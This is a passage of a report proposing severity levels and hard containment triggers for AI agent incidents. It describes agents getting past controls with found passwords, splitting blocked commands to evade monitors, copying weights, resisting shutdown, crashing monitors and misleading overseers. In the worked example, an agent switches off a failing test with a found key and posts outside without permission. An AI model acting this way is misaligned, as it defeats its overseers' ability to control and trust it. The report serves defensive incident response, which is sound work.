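An agent without permission to change a shared database finds an engineer's password in a settings file and uses it to finish its job. This is an S2 because the agent got past a control, even though the work is correct and the data is fine.

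An event can also reach S2 through harm alone. Suppose a customer-service chatbot promises forty people refunds that the company doesn't owe, and the company pays them $6,000. The customers are outsiders, but the chatbot has permission to talk to them, so this isn't an unauthorised outside effect. tianpan.co's *The AI Incident Severity Taxonomy* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a law firm filed a brief without noticing a language model's errors. This led to an emergency hearing, a public apology and a bar inquiry. The article raises the question of whether that was a sev-0 or a sev-2 in the software numbering, where 0 is worst. On this report's scale it would be an S2 for limited real harm, since a lawyer filed the brief and no agent exceeded its limits. It would become an S3 if a client lost a case as a result.

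At S2 and above, one person takes formal command. Microsoft's workflow allows 15 minutes to classify the event and name that person. Separate Microsoft guidance on responding to AI incidents says the commander needn't be the top technical expert, as long as everybody knows who decides. It also gives containment priority over investigation, though the two run in parallel. In the database example, the commander would pause the agent and any others on the same job, then change the engineer's password, all within an hour.

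### S3: Major

An incident can qualify as S3 in three ways. The first is an unauthorised effect outside the operator's systems, as when an agent that was only supposed to compare prices places an order on a supplier's live site. The second is evasion of a monitor, a person or system that reviews an agent's actions and raises alarms. For example, if a monitor blocks a command, the agent might split it into four harmless-looking commands that together do the same thing. The third is serious or spreading harm, as when a medical chatbot gives a wrong dose and a patient needs hospital treatment.

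METR's rubric groups the subversion of routine security with the subversion of routine monitoring. This report puts them on different levels because an agent that bypasses a control usually leaves a trace in the monitor's log, while an agent that evades the monitor damages the log itself. People would use that log to grade everything else, and they can no longer rely on it when it shows nothing wrong.

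At S3, a senior commander takes over within 15 minutes, with security and legal staff on the call. The commander should assume that other copies of the model may do the same thing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies advise operators to shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and investigate whether they were involved. Unlike S2, S3 also requires somebody to contact the outside party.

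### S4: Emergency

If engineers send a stop command to 400 agents and only 397 confirm that they have stopped, the incident is S4 until someone finds out whether the other three crashed or are still working. An incident is also S4 if model weights are copied out of the operator's systems, an agent is running on a machine that nobody at the company can reach, or an agent resists shutdown.

None of these requires harm to have occurred. Gomez and colleagues explain that waiting for harm would be a mistake because a developer can see that someone has stolen a model's weights but can't see what happens to them afterwards. By the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be severe and irreversible.

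In the S4 harm criterion, "irreversible" means a death or permanent injury that the system plausibly caused, or an unrecoverable loss that threatens the organisation or a large number of people. The definition is narrow because a broader one would make every misdirected email an emergency. Smaller irreversible losses, such as the loss of a research dataset with no backup, are serious harm and belong in S3.

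The chief executive is in charge because the response may stop the whole business, but the first action can't wait for a phone call. Participants at NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, MeriTalk reports. Automated systems or the on-call engineer therefore have to act before telling the chief executive.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates accidental loss of control from the adversarial kind, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control. It recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, and deliberately authorised measures for adversarial cases. The distinction is useful for planning, but responders will rarely know in the first minutes which kind they face. An S4 response on this scale therefore starts with the same halt in both cases, and the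 people in charge can adapt it later.

### The grading procedure

The grader works through five steps in order.

1. **Check the hard triggers.** If any condition on the list holds, start the named containment action and note the floor it sets. Do this before scoring anything.
2. **Score the harm.** Count the harm so far, plus what the agent could do with any access it still holds.
3. **Score control.** Establish which safeguards the agent got past and what it would take to stop it now.
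4. **Apply the floors.** Take the highest level from the first three steps. Judgement may raise it.
5. **Deal with missing facts.** If an unanswered question separates two levels, use the higher one until somebody answers it.

The triggers come first because scoring takes time. International health rules follow the same order. Governments must always report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza to the World Health Organization. For other outbreaks, a government answers four questions and must notify the organization within 24 hours if two or more answers are "yes".

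The criteria for the second and third steps must be simple enough for a tired person to apply. The money limits here assume annual sales of about $50 million, and a larger or smaller company would set different ones.

| Level | Harm | Control |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | Ordinary controls stopped the agent |
| S1 | Staff time and up to $1,000 | The agent broke an instruction but got past no safeguard |
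| S2 | Up to $100,000, nobody hurt, number affected known | The agent got past a safeguard, and one command stops it |
| S3 | Up to $10 million, someone needs medical treatment, or the number affected is still rising | The agent evaded a monitor or acted outside, or several teams must work together to stop it |
| S4 | Above $10 million, a death or permanent injury, or mass harm | Stopping the agent needs another company's help, nobody knows how, or nobody is sure that it has stopped |

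Access that the agent still holds counts in the second step because the agent could use it to do damage while people are discussing the incident. Once staff have changed a password that the agent took, and the system's log shows that the agent never used it, only the actual harm counts.

The fifth step is a common rule in incident response. Lilly Tech Systems advises responders to assign the higher severity when in doubt and downgrade later, because upgrading in the middle of an incident wastes time. A simple calculation also supports the rule. Suppose that treating a real S3 as an S2 does twenty times as much damage as treating a real S2 as an S3. If *p* is the probability that the event is really an S3, choosing the higher grade does less damage on average when 20*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/21 (about 5 per cent). The ratio of twenty is invented, but an organisation can agree on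 its own ratio beforehand, and the higher grade will be the better choice whenever under-reacting does much more damage than over-reacting.

Without a limit, this step would make every incident an S4, since nobody can prove that an agent did nothing else. The higher level should apply only if the agent could have caused an incident that severe. For example, an agent on a machine with no network connection can't have touched an outside system, so nobody has to prove that it didn't. Each open question also needs a deadline and a named person to resolve it. Otherwise uncertainty becomes a reason to suspend everything indefinitely, which Japan AISI warns about.

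### Raising and lowering a level

Anyone may raise an incident's severity level immediately and without approval. This works only if a mistaken alarm does not harm the person who raised it. Microsoft lists "psychologically safe escalation" among the practices that carry over unchanged from ordinary incident response. An international aviation rule states that the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Gomez and colleagues consider that principle essential for getting enough near-miss reports to make the data useful.

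Lowering a level should be harder than raising it. As with floors, it requires a fact, either that the condition never held or that somebody has answered the question that kept the level up. The same applies when an incident is rated S4 because control was "in doubt". Even though the doubt was real, the level can fall if the evidence shows that control was never lost.

Neither successful containment nor a general sense of calm is a reason to lower an incident's grade. Containment makes the incident less urgent, but it doesn't change what the agent did, so the investigation should still match the original level.

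The evidence has to come from a source the agent couldn't write to. The TechRadar article recommends treating an agent's account of itself as only a claim and relying on logs that the receiving system creates and the agent can't reach. National Law Review reports that the US agencies want humans to verify key facts, with cross-checks by models from outside the original model's family. A second copy of the same model would be a poor check because it may share the first one's blind spots.

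The higher an incident's grade, the further from the team the decision to lower it should be. A team lead can lower an S1, and the incident commander can lower an S2 with a written reason. Lowering an S3 requires the agreement of someone outside the team that runs the system. Only the executive in charge can lower an S4, based on a written finding from someone outside that team. A manager whose product launch depends on the agent shouldn't decide at any level. Lowering a grade doesn't automatically restart anything, because restarting requires its own checks.

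### A worked example

A US software company has forty AI agents doing routine maintenance overnight, using a model rented from a supplier. One agent is updating an open-source library in an internal billing tool. At 02:10, a monitor reports that the agent has opened a file of passwords and keys outside its task folder.

The on-call engineer finds that no hard trigger applies. She sees no sign of harm, and the agent's permissions covered the file, so the event appears to be an overstep, S1. But the file holds a key to a test server, and she doesn't know whether the agent used it. If it did, it got past a control. The network diagram shows no connection from the test server to the internet, so she has no evidence of an outside effect. She grades the event S2, pauses the agent and the two other agents on the same job, and asks a colleague for the server's log.

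| Time | What the responders know | What they don't know | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The agent opened a file containing a key | Whether it used the key | S2 |
| 03:00 | It used the key to switch off a failing test; the server has an internet connection | Whether anything went out | S3 |
| 03:30 | The supplier's dashboard shows 41 sessions, and the company started 40 agents | What the extra session is | S4 |
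| 04:30 | A colleague started the extra session; the agent posted one message on a public site | Whether the message did harm | S3 |
| 10:00 | The message was an accurate bug report | Why the agent acted as it did | S3 |
| Three days later | Two other agents had opened the same file that month | Nothing that affects the grade | S3, final |

The log arrives at 03:00. It shows that the agent used the key at 01:52 to switch off an automated test that kept failing, which confirms the S2 grade. It also shows that the server has had an internet connection since the spring, which is missing from the network diagram. The agent could therefore have reached the internet, and nobody has yet examined the outgoing traffic, so the grade goes up to S3 and a senior commander takes over.

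At 03:30 a security engineer notices that the supplier's dashboard lists one more session than it should. The extra session could be a copy of the agent that nobody controls. The on-call engineer withdraws the company's access to the model without waiting for permission, which stops all the sessions, and then wakes the deputy chief executive. The company loses a night's maintenance work.

Fifteen minutes later, a colleague in the Lisbon office calls to ask why her session ended. The security engineer checks the supplier's records and confirms that the extra session came from her laptop. No agent was ever out of control, so the S4 condition was never met. The deputy chief executive lowers the grade based on the security engineer's written finding.

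The incident can't be rated below S3 because the firewall log, which has since arrived, shows that the agent contacted people outside the company. At 01:58 it used the company's account to post a message on the public page where the library's volunteers track bugs. The commander writes to the volunteers, and at 10:00 one replies that the agent's report was accurate and that he has already fixed the bug. The agents' manager now asks for an S2, since the only outside effect was helpful. The commander refuses because the agent didn't have permission to contact outsiders.

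After three days, investigators confirm the S3 rating. They also find two S1 entries from earlier that month, when other agents had opened the same file but used nothing in it. Each time, the team lead had narrowed only that agent's permissions. If anyone had connected the two entries, the company could have moved the keys before the third agent found them.

### A control failed, but nothing followed

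At the bottom of the scale, people will probably disagree most often about whether an incident is S1 or S2. If an agent gets past a safeguard, does nothing with the access, and stops when told, a manager can reasonably say that nothing happened.

But a safeguard that failed to stop one agent will presumably fail to stop the next, and the harmless result depended on the goal this agent happened to have. Microsoft's workflow supports the stricter view. It rates a detected policy bypass as High, the second of its four levels, because of the potential for harm. An S2 rating also fits the problem because it means someone looks at the safeguard within the hour instead of the next day.

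A control is something that enforces a limit, such as a password, a permission setting or a filter. Getting past one is a bypass, S2. A sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "don't open the finance folder", states a limit but doesn't enforce it, so breaking it is an overstep, S1. If an engineer discovers a misconfigured firewall that no agent has passed through, there is no incident to grade, and the fault goes to the ordinary repair queue.

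The rule is somewhat unfair to careful operators. Suppose a company has three safeguards in a row, and an agent defeats the first but not the second. The company records an S2, while a less careful competitor with nothing for the agent to defeat records an S1 for the same behaviour. This is acceptable in a scale that guides the response inside one organisation, but it makes S2 counts unsuitable for comparing companies.

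### The outside effect was harmless

The dispute between S2 and S3 is harder to settle. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, with no resulting harm. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who refused. Under the criteria here, all ten runs are at least S3, which someone who cares mainly about harm will find excessive.

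The best reason for the strict rule is that the operator can't tell on its own whether the effect was harmless. Its logs record what the agent sent, but only the outside party can see what happened at the other end. In the worked example, nobody at the company knew the message was harmless until a volunteer replied eight hours later. The operator also can't contain anything on someone else's machine. Both problems require somebody to contact the outside party, and S3 is the first level at which that happens.

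An "effect" means that the agent changed something outside, used access that the public doesn't have, or sent something to a person. Reading a public page doesn't count, because otherwise an agent that loaded the wrong web page would cause an S3. A blocked connection attempt isn't an S3 either, but a message that a stranger reads and deletes is.

The rule oddly ranks the helpful bug report (S3) above an agent that does $90,000 of damage inside the company (S2). This is tolerable because the grade only determines who acts and how fast. The senior commander can close the bug report soon after hearing from the volunteers, while the S2 may keep its commander busy for a week. The ranking would be a bigger problem if harmless outside effects became so frequent that senior staff stopped taking S3 calls seriously. Then the organisation should remove the agents' outside access before it weakens the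 criterion.

### Why five levels

A severity level is worth having if people act differently when an event reaches it. By that test, having fewer levels can be better. The committee that coordinates international humanitarian agencies used to grade crises L1, L2 and L3. Gomez and colleagues note that in 2018 it replaced these grades with a single decision on whether to scale up the response.

Three is a popular number in work on severe AI events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, separates an AI incident from an AI emergency and an AI crisis. Three levels suit a government, which will hear mostly about the worst events. A company also has to deal with everything below them, and merging levels has a cost:

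- If it merged S1 with S2, bypassed safeguards would wait until the next working day along with the accidentally deleted folders.
- If it merged S3 with S4, the chief executive would get a call about every stray message, and would soon hand the job to someone with less authority.
- Merging S0 with S1 would cost least, and a company that wanted four levels could start there.

Ten levels would be worse than five, mainly because no organisation has ten different responses. Graders would also disagree more often, because ten levels have nine boundaries and five have only four. If events are spread evenly along the scale and graders disagree about those within a fixed distance of a boundary, ten levels produce 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 times as many disputes. Most of these disputes would not change what anyone did next.

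A five-level scale can still fail if most events get the same grade. That grade will most likely be S2, because an S3 means waking a senior colleague and an S0 may look careless afterwards, so a nervous grader picks the middle. Suppose a company has 200 events a month, grades 70 per cent of them S2, and needs three hours of a commander's time for each S2. That is 420 hours a month, more than two full-time people can work. The commanders will start to skim, and serious S2s will get as little attention as trivial ones.

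Published incidents would cluster at S3 instead. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and about half of them reached an outside party. That probably reflects what companies choose to publish, since S0s and S1s mostly stay in internal logs. If a company's complete log showed the same pattern, the problem would be its agents rather than the severity scale.

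An organisation should count its events by level every few months. If too many fall in S2, it should compare the S2 events that needed a commander with those that didn't, find an observable difference between them, and rewrite the criterion around that difference. This is better than adding an "S2.5", which would only create another boundary to argue over.

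## The events that force containment

The grading procedure first checks for hard triggers, so somebody has to write the list of triggers before the first incident. Each trigger needs five parts: a condition that people or software can observe, a threshold, a minimum severity level, a named action, and a person or system to carry it out.

US stock exchanges have a rule of this kind. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, the exchanges class it as a Level 1 decline and halt trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent is Level 3 and ends trading until the next session. The exchanges don't have to decide before halting trading whether the sellers are panicking or have good reasons.

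Suppose a company promises in its AI policy that the responsible team will take appropriate steps in cases of serious misbehaviour. The table compares that promise with a trigger that people could use.

| Part | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An agent misbehaves | An agent uses a password or key that nobody issued to it |
| Threshold | "Serious" | Once |
| Minimum level | "High priority" | S2 |
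| Action | Appropriate steps | Pause the agent and cancel the key |
| Who acts | The responsible team | The access system, or the on-call engineer if that fails |

An engineer responding to an alarm could spend an hour interpreting a vague trigger, deciding whether it is serious for an agent to read a colleague's email and which team is responsible. With a usable trigger, she only has to check the access log. A good way to test a draft trigger is to give the same log to two engineers who can't confer. If they disagree about whether the trigger fired, the wording needs more work.

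The EU's AI Act counts any "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident. Gomez and colleagues think this definition is impractical to apply under time pressure. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest defining measurable proxies before any incident. For a hiring tool, a proxy could be that one group's acceptance rate falls below four-fifths of another's, a rule of thumb US employment regulators already use.

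The containment action needs as much care as the condition that triggers it, and it mustn't depend on the agent's cooperation. An agent works through a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that telling an agent to stop does little if it can still use its tools. The action should therefore cut off access at the harness or the network. Even then, Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* notes, stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system.

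Someone also has to work out beforehand what the action would disrupt. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends a containment decision tree that covers what staff can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing would cause. If the named action would shut down the company's main product, staff will hesitate to use it or will quietly disable the trigger.

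### Escalation before harm

The framework that Gomez and colleagues published in April 2026 includes a short list of triggers that don't wait for harm. Its purpose is to decide when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Was an AI system a cause? If the evidence is weak, the incident stays under assessment while somebody looks for more.
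2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field, not even military use.
3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor adds up their harm and treats them as one.
5. Does the harm fall into a recognised category, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale?
6. Does stopping its spread across borders require international coordination?
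7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries that call for coordination?
8. Was it a near miss or hazard that points to a risk elsewhere?

An incident that meets the third, fifth, sixth or seventh criterion is escalated. Meeting the eighth leads only to an alert, which gives other countries information or support. Other incidents lead to no international action.

An incident meets the third criterion if any one of three conditions holds. The first is that a model has given expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is that someone has taken the weights of a model whose abilities, without safeguards, would add significantly to the risk of misuse, and nobody has confirmed containment. The third is that the developer has no confirmed ability to intervene in a system, correct it or shut it down. The criterion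 does not require proof that harm has followed.

Existing law mostly requires harm. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, covers theft of weights and loss of control, but Gomez and colleagues note that it does so only when they lead to outcomes such as death or bodily injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

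The order of the framework's criteria has a flaw, though. If a human hacker steals a model's weights, the AI system did not cause the theft, so an assessor who reads the first criterion literally would answer "no" and discard the incident before reaching the criterion that covers it. The designers presumably meant the model's role in later misuse to count. Still, a responder under pressure may well read the question literally, and checking the triggers first avoids the problem.

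The wording of the third criterion also falls short of the framework's own standard for testable thresholds, because two specialists could disagree about what is "expert-level" or "significant". A company can fix this for weights by listing in advance the models whose theft would count. The question about control works better because it depends on confirmed ability, so any doubt counts as a "yes". But a developer that has never tested its stop command can't confirm that it works and, read literally, the question would require it to escalate all the time. Homeland Security Newswire recommends a stand-down drill that would help provide this confirmation, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they no longer have access and have stopped all activity.

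### Three conditions for acting early

The framework's case for acting before harm occurs rests on three conditions: there is little time to intervene, the chance of severe and possibly irreversible harm is high if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the cause and the effect. The three triggers don't all meet these conditions equally well.

There is little time to stop a theft of model weights. One terabyte of weights would take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to copy over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, and a little over two hours at one gigabit a second. Containment that waits for somebody to confirm the theft will usually start too late to stop it, so the trigger should be an unusual transfer rather than a completed one.

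Weapons assistance is less clear-cut. Building a weapon may take someone months, which gives the police some time, but the developer has almost none because nobody can take back an answer that a user has already read. The developer can still stop that user from getting the next answer and other people from using the same trick.

Requiring a high chance of harm seems too strict. Most people who get a dangerous answer will probably never build anything, and an agent that fails to confirm a shutdown has often just crashed. The decision to contain should depend on how the risk compares with the cost of stopping. Suppose a halt costs $100,000 and has an even chance of preventing a loss of $100 million. The halt is worth its cost if the probability of that loss without it is above 1 in 500. A trigger that is usually wrong can therefore be justified when the action is cheap, but more expensive actions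 need much better evidence.

Gomez and colleagues make a related argument from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when an action may do irreversible damage and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the option to decide later has a value of its own. Pausing an agent preserves that option, since staff can restart it the next day, but letting it run may eliminate it. The argument is weaker when the pause does lasting damage, for example to a patient who depends on the system.

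The third condition explains why waiting for confirmation may be useless. The evidence that would settle the matter may never reach the person who has to decide. For example, a developer may see that a model gave dangerous help but not what happens in the user's garage, while the police may find the garage without knowing about the conversation.

The trigger for losing control of an agent should clearly still apply when the agent is inside the developer's own data centre. The third condition, visibility, fails in that case because the developer can see both what went wrong and what the agent is doing. But that condition is a reason to tell other people, which is the framework's purpose. The time available and the relative harms of halting and waiting are enough for a company to decide whether to halt its own agents.

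### The diseases that governments must always report

The framework's precedent is the "always notify" list in the International Health Regulations, which covers smallpox and three other diseases. A government must report even a single case of any of them, no matter how severe anyone thinks it is.

The rules skip the severity assessment for smallpox because it wouldn't change the decision. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, so a new case would mean that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, that somebody had released it, or that eradication had failed, and any of these would need to be reported. Likewise, every likely explanation for a good AI trigger should call for the same first step. If more copies of a model are running than the operator started, the operator needs to stop them whether the cause is a thief, an agent or a billing error.

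The regulations have a second list, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola. A government must carry out the assessment for any event involving one of these diseases, but it does not necessarily have to notify. This is a useful model for AI incidents that somebody must look at even though the right response is uncertain.

The analogy is also weaker in other ways. Laboratories can test for smallpox, but no laboratory test can show that a developer has lost control of an agent. More importantly, the regulations require a government to send a notification, which takes little effort and can be corrected the next day. Halting a company's systems by mistake does more damage. The always-notify list is therefore good evidence for automatic escalation but only indirect evidence for automatic containment. The stock exchange halt is a closer precedent for containment.

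### The shutdown practices of October 2026

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommend automatic containment. They advise operators to write a control policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, and to build infrastructure that enforces it automatically. They also recommend mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate agent activity after an incident or near miss.

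Under the sixth of the agencies' ten practices, operators should have shutdown policies ready for "unintended activity", for controls that fail, and for monitors that go down or show signs of tampering, according to The Vanguard USA. These categories need to be more specific before they can serve as triggers. "Unintended activity" is nearly as vague as "serious misbehaviour", since it could include an agent formatting a report incorrectly. A monitor outage is much easier to recognise and only needs a time limit. The agencies leave the thresholds to each operator.

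National Law Review reports that after shutting down an agent, operators should revoke any credentials it accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and close off any way it could return or continue, such as backdoors in code and hidden communication channels. Cancelling a single session isn't always enough for containment, because something the agent left behind may persist after it stops.

All ten practices are voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA intend them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, but say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. NSA's own announcement (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses these systems to adopt them. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, in which case ignoring them could become expensive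 even if no law requires them.

The NSA announcement also describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The broader joint definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the operator. An organisation should base its triggers on the joint definition, because an agent that disables a monitor inside a test environment may have had no real-world impact yet.

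### A short list of triggers

The nine triggers below turn these ideas into checkable conditions. The last column gives the source of each idea, but the thresholds and floors are illustrative, and no agency has endorsed them. A company would set its own.

| Condition | Floor | First action | Idea from |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 gigabyte leaves a store of model weights for an unapproved address | S4 | The network gateway cuts the store's outgoing links | Gomez and colleagues |
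| The harness can't confirm that an agent stopped within 60 seconds of a stop command | S4 | The access system cancels the keys of every copy that might be involved | Gomez and colleagues |
| More copies of a model are running than people or approved programs started | S4 | The on-call engineer cuts off all copies of that model | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| A specialist confirms that a model gave help on the developer's list of forbidden weapons tasks | S4 | The on-call engineer locks the account and blocks the topic on every copy | Gomez and colleagues |
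| An agent disables a monitor, changes its settings or edits its log | S3 | The harness stops the agent and pauses similar ones | The Vanguard USA, on the agencies' practices |
| A monitor sends no signal for two minutes while its agents are running | S2 | The harness pauses those agents | The Vanguard USA, on the agencies' practices |
| An agent in a sealed test environment gets a reply from the internet | S2 | The gateway cuts the environment's network link | NSA |
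| An agent uses a password or key that nobody issued to it, or opens a decoy file | S2 | The access system cancels the key and the harness pauses the agent | NSA; The Vanguard USA |
| A control blocks an agent's attempt to copy weights, disable a monitor or prevent a shutdown | S2 | The harness pauses the agent | NIST, NSA and CISA |

These are only the first actions, and the rest of the response for that level follows. The ordinary criteria can raise an incident above its floor. For example, if the agent in the sealed test environment also messaged a stranger, the incident would rise to S3.

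The 1-gigabyte limit catches a theft when only a thousandth of the model has been copied, which takes under a second on the 10-gigabit connection in the earlier example. The limit has to be above zero because a server exchanges small amounts of data with other machines all day. A patient thief could stay below it by sending the file in small pieces, so the gateway should apply the limit to the total over several weeks rather than to each transfer.

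The trigger for extra copies reflects the agencies' advice to watch for channels that would let someone run a model without monitoring. It would have fired in the earlier example, where the unexplained 41st session turned out to be a colleague's laptop and the false alarm caused the company to lose a night's maintenance. A company that finds such false alarms too disruptive could require staff to register every session before it starts.

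The trigger for weapons assistance is the least satisfactory of the nine because it depends on a specialist's opinion. Software that scans conversations can't reliably distinguish a chemistry student from a poisoner, so a company shouldn't declare an S4 each time the software flags a conversation. Instead, the software locks the account immediately, which inconveniences one user, and the S4 response waits for the specialist's review. She compares the model's answer with a written list of forbidden tasks, so she doesn't have to decide in each case what "expert-level" means.

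The first response to weapons assistance is to block the topic everywhere, instead of the usual S4 halt. The block stops the next person from getting the answer, while shutting down every copy of a popular chatbot wouldn't recover the answer already given. If the block fails when staff test it, the usual S4 halt applies.

The last trigger in the table is an exception to the rule that a blocked attempt is an S0. An agent that tries and fails to open a payroll folder may have looked in the wrong place, but very few ordinary tasks would lead an agent to copy its own weights or switch off a monitor. Whether such an attempt succeeds depends on the quality of the control, and every other copy of the agent might make the same attempt where the control is weaker.

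### Why a silent monitor is on the list

A crash in monitoring software is a reason to pause agents, even if no agent has done anything wrong, because operators rely on the absence of alarms as evidence that all is well. That evidence is only valid while the monitor works.

Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one hour out of a thousand, and a working monitor catches 95 per cent of such acts. After an hour without an alarm, the chance that something dangerous happened is about 1 in 20,000. If the monitor had crashed, the lack of alarms is no evidence that the agent was safe, so the chance is still 1 in 1,000, twenty times as high, even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

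The real difference may be larger, because the agent could have caused the outage. TechRadar notes that agents have weakened their own monitors. National Law Review reports that the agencies also advise operators to assume that the output a monitor reads may contain exploits aimed at the monitor. An agent could in principle crash its monitor by writing something the monitor can't handle, and from outside this would look like an ordinary fault.

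The monitor sends a regular signal, and the harness lets the agents work only while that signal keeps arriving, much as a train brakes automatically when its driver stops responding. This is safer than waiting for a person to notice an outage, because a monitor that has failed can't send an alert.

The S2 floor applies because nobody was watching the agents during the outage, so what they did is unknown. The grade can fall if another log that the agents couldn't alter shows that they did nothing unusual. If no such log exists, the event stays at S2. Evidence that an agent caused the outage raises it to S3.

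The action covers only the agents that the monitor watches. Pausing every agent in the company would be the kind of excessive suspension that Japan AISI warns about. Some agents do work that can't stop for even two minutes, such as directing ambulances. They need a backup monitor that takes over automatically, or a person who can do the agents' work.

### What to leave to judgement

A condition belongs on the list only if somebody can check it quickly and it rarely has an innocent explanation, which rules out many worrying kinds of behaviour.

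The list covers one form of deception that leaves a clear trace, interference with a monitor, and graders assess the rest. METR's catalogue includes many cases in which an agent misled its user to some degree, ranging from overstating how well a task went to actively trying to fool someone who looked closely. An automatic halt for any false statement would stop agents constantly.

Alarming text is a poor trigger for containment. An agent whose notes mention escaping its environment may be planning to escape, summarising a news story or testing the environment's security as instructed. A person who reads the notes in context can usually tell which, but software that searches for keywords will often get it wrong.

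The cause of an incident doesn't work as a trigger either, since responders can rarely tell at first whether an attacker was behind it. They can see that the agent used a key nobody gave it, which is enough to start containment.

Slow harms need a different approach. If a companion chatbot makes thousands of users emotionally dependent over a year, the harm may be severe and hard to reverse, and perhaps nobody sees all of it. But there is time to investigate, and no single moment at which a trigger could fire. Gomez and colleagues recommend rules that group smaller incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period. A company could combine this with the idea of the second disease list. For example, if ten complaints with the same apparent cause arrived in a month, a named person would have to assess them within a week but would be free to reach her own conclusion.

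If an event isn't on the list, the usual criteria still apply, and anyone can still raise its grade or pause the agent. The list should change as agents gain new abilities. Gomez and colleagues suggest regularly reviewing the conditions for immediate escalation, and cite the EU's annual review of its banned AI practices as a precedent. An incident is a good reason to add a trigger if the responders had all the facts they needed and still spent an hour arguing about whether to stop the agent.

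## Why some triggers leave no room for judgement

Under a hard trigger, an engineer must stop an agent even when she is fairly sure the alarm is false. She may well be right, and she probably knows the system better than whoever wrote the rule. The rule makes sense only if engineers' mistakes in judging alarms would do more harm than all the unnecessary halts.

### Speed and incentives

If operators spend half an hour on a call deciding whether to stop an agent that takes one action every two seconds, it will take 900 more actions, and 400 such agents will take 360,000. This delay is a good reason to let software take the first step, but a weaker reason to exclude judgement, since an organisation could also let one on-call engineer decide alone within a minute.

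Incentives are harder to fix. A halt is certain to cost money, which comes straight out of the budget of the people who order it. Carrying on might cause harm, but much of that harm would fall on strangers. Suppose a halt costs a company $5 million and a real incident does $500 million of damage, of which the company would pay $50 million. If you count all the damage, halting is worthwhile when the chance of a real incident is above 1 per cent. If you count only the company's share, the chance has to be above 10 per cent. A manager who counts only the company's share and honestly estimates the chance at 5 per cent would let the agent run.

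Experience tends to make people more reluctant to halt a system, because they see the day of work lost but not the accident the halt prevented. Writing the rule months before an incident avoids some of this pressure, because nobody knows yet whose product launch it will interrupt.

### How harmless deviations become normal

Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. From 1981, engineers sometimes found after a flight that hot gas had damaged the rings, although the design was supposed to prevent this. The shuttle landed safely each time. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, studied the damage, decided the risk was acceptable and kept flying.

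In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She found that managers mostly followed procedure and documented their reasons, but each anomaly they accepted became part of the standard for judging the next. Her account is more worrying than the usual one, in which managers broke the rules to meet a schedule.

On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was far colder. A NASA manager objected that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent launch criteria. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

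The manager's objection had some merit, since nobody could prove that night that 53 degrees was the correct limit. If the launch criteria had included that limit, the countdown would have stopped without anyone having to prove the limit was right.

The space shuttle's first 24 flights returned their crews safely, which was some evidence of safety, but less than it seemed. Even if 12 per cent of launches ended in disaster, a run of 24 successes would still happen about one time in twenty. A team whose agents have used borrowed passwords thirty times without causing harm has similarly limited evidence of safety, and the thirty-first case will look routine. A fixed trigger will still fire on that case, provided nobody has raised the threshold.

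### When the agent supplies the evidence

After an alarm, people ask what the agent was trying to do, and much of the answer comes from the agent's own notes and messages. These are only claims, so a reassuring one is very weak evidence of what the agent intended.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the agents that set off a particular alarm are hiding something. An innocent agent gives a convincing explanation 90 per cent of the time, and a deceptive one does so 85 per cent of the time. After a convincing explanation, the probability that the agent is hiding something is 0.0425 ÷ (0.0425 + 0.855), or about 4.7 per cent, barely lower than before. The people who heard the explanation will probably feel much more reassured than such a small drop justifies.

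Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises the same concern about whole models. It recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers examine whether "much of the key evidence is suspect" because the systems have manipulated it.

A fixed trigger has the same weakness if the agent can edit the log that sets it off. An agent that knows the threshold may also stay just below it, and a suspicious human can handle that better than a rule can.

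### The cost of judgement

The previous section compared halting with doing nothing. A fairer comparison is between a rule that always halts and a person who halts when it seems justified. All the figures here are invented:

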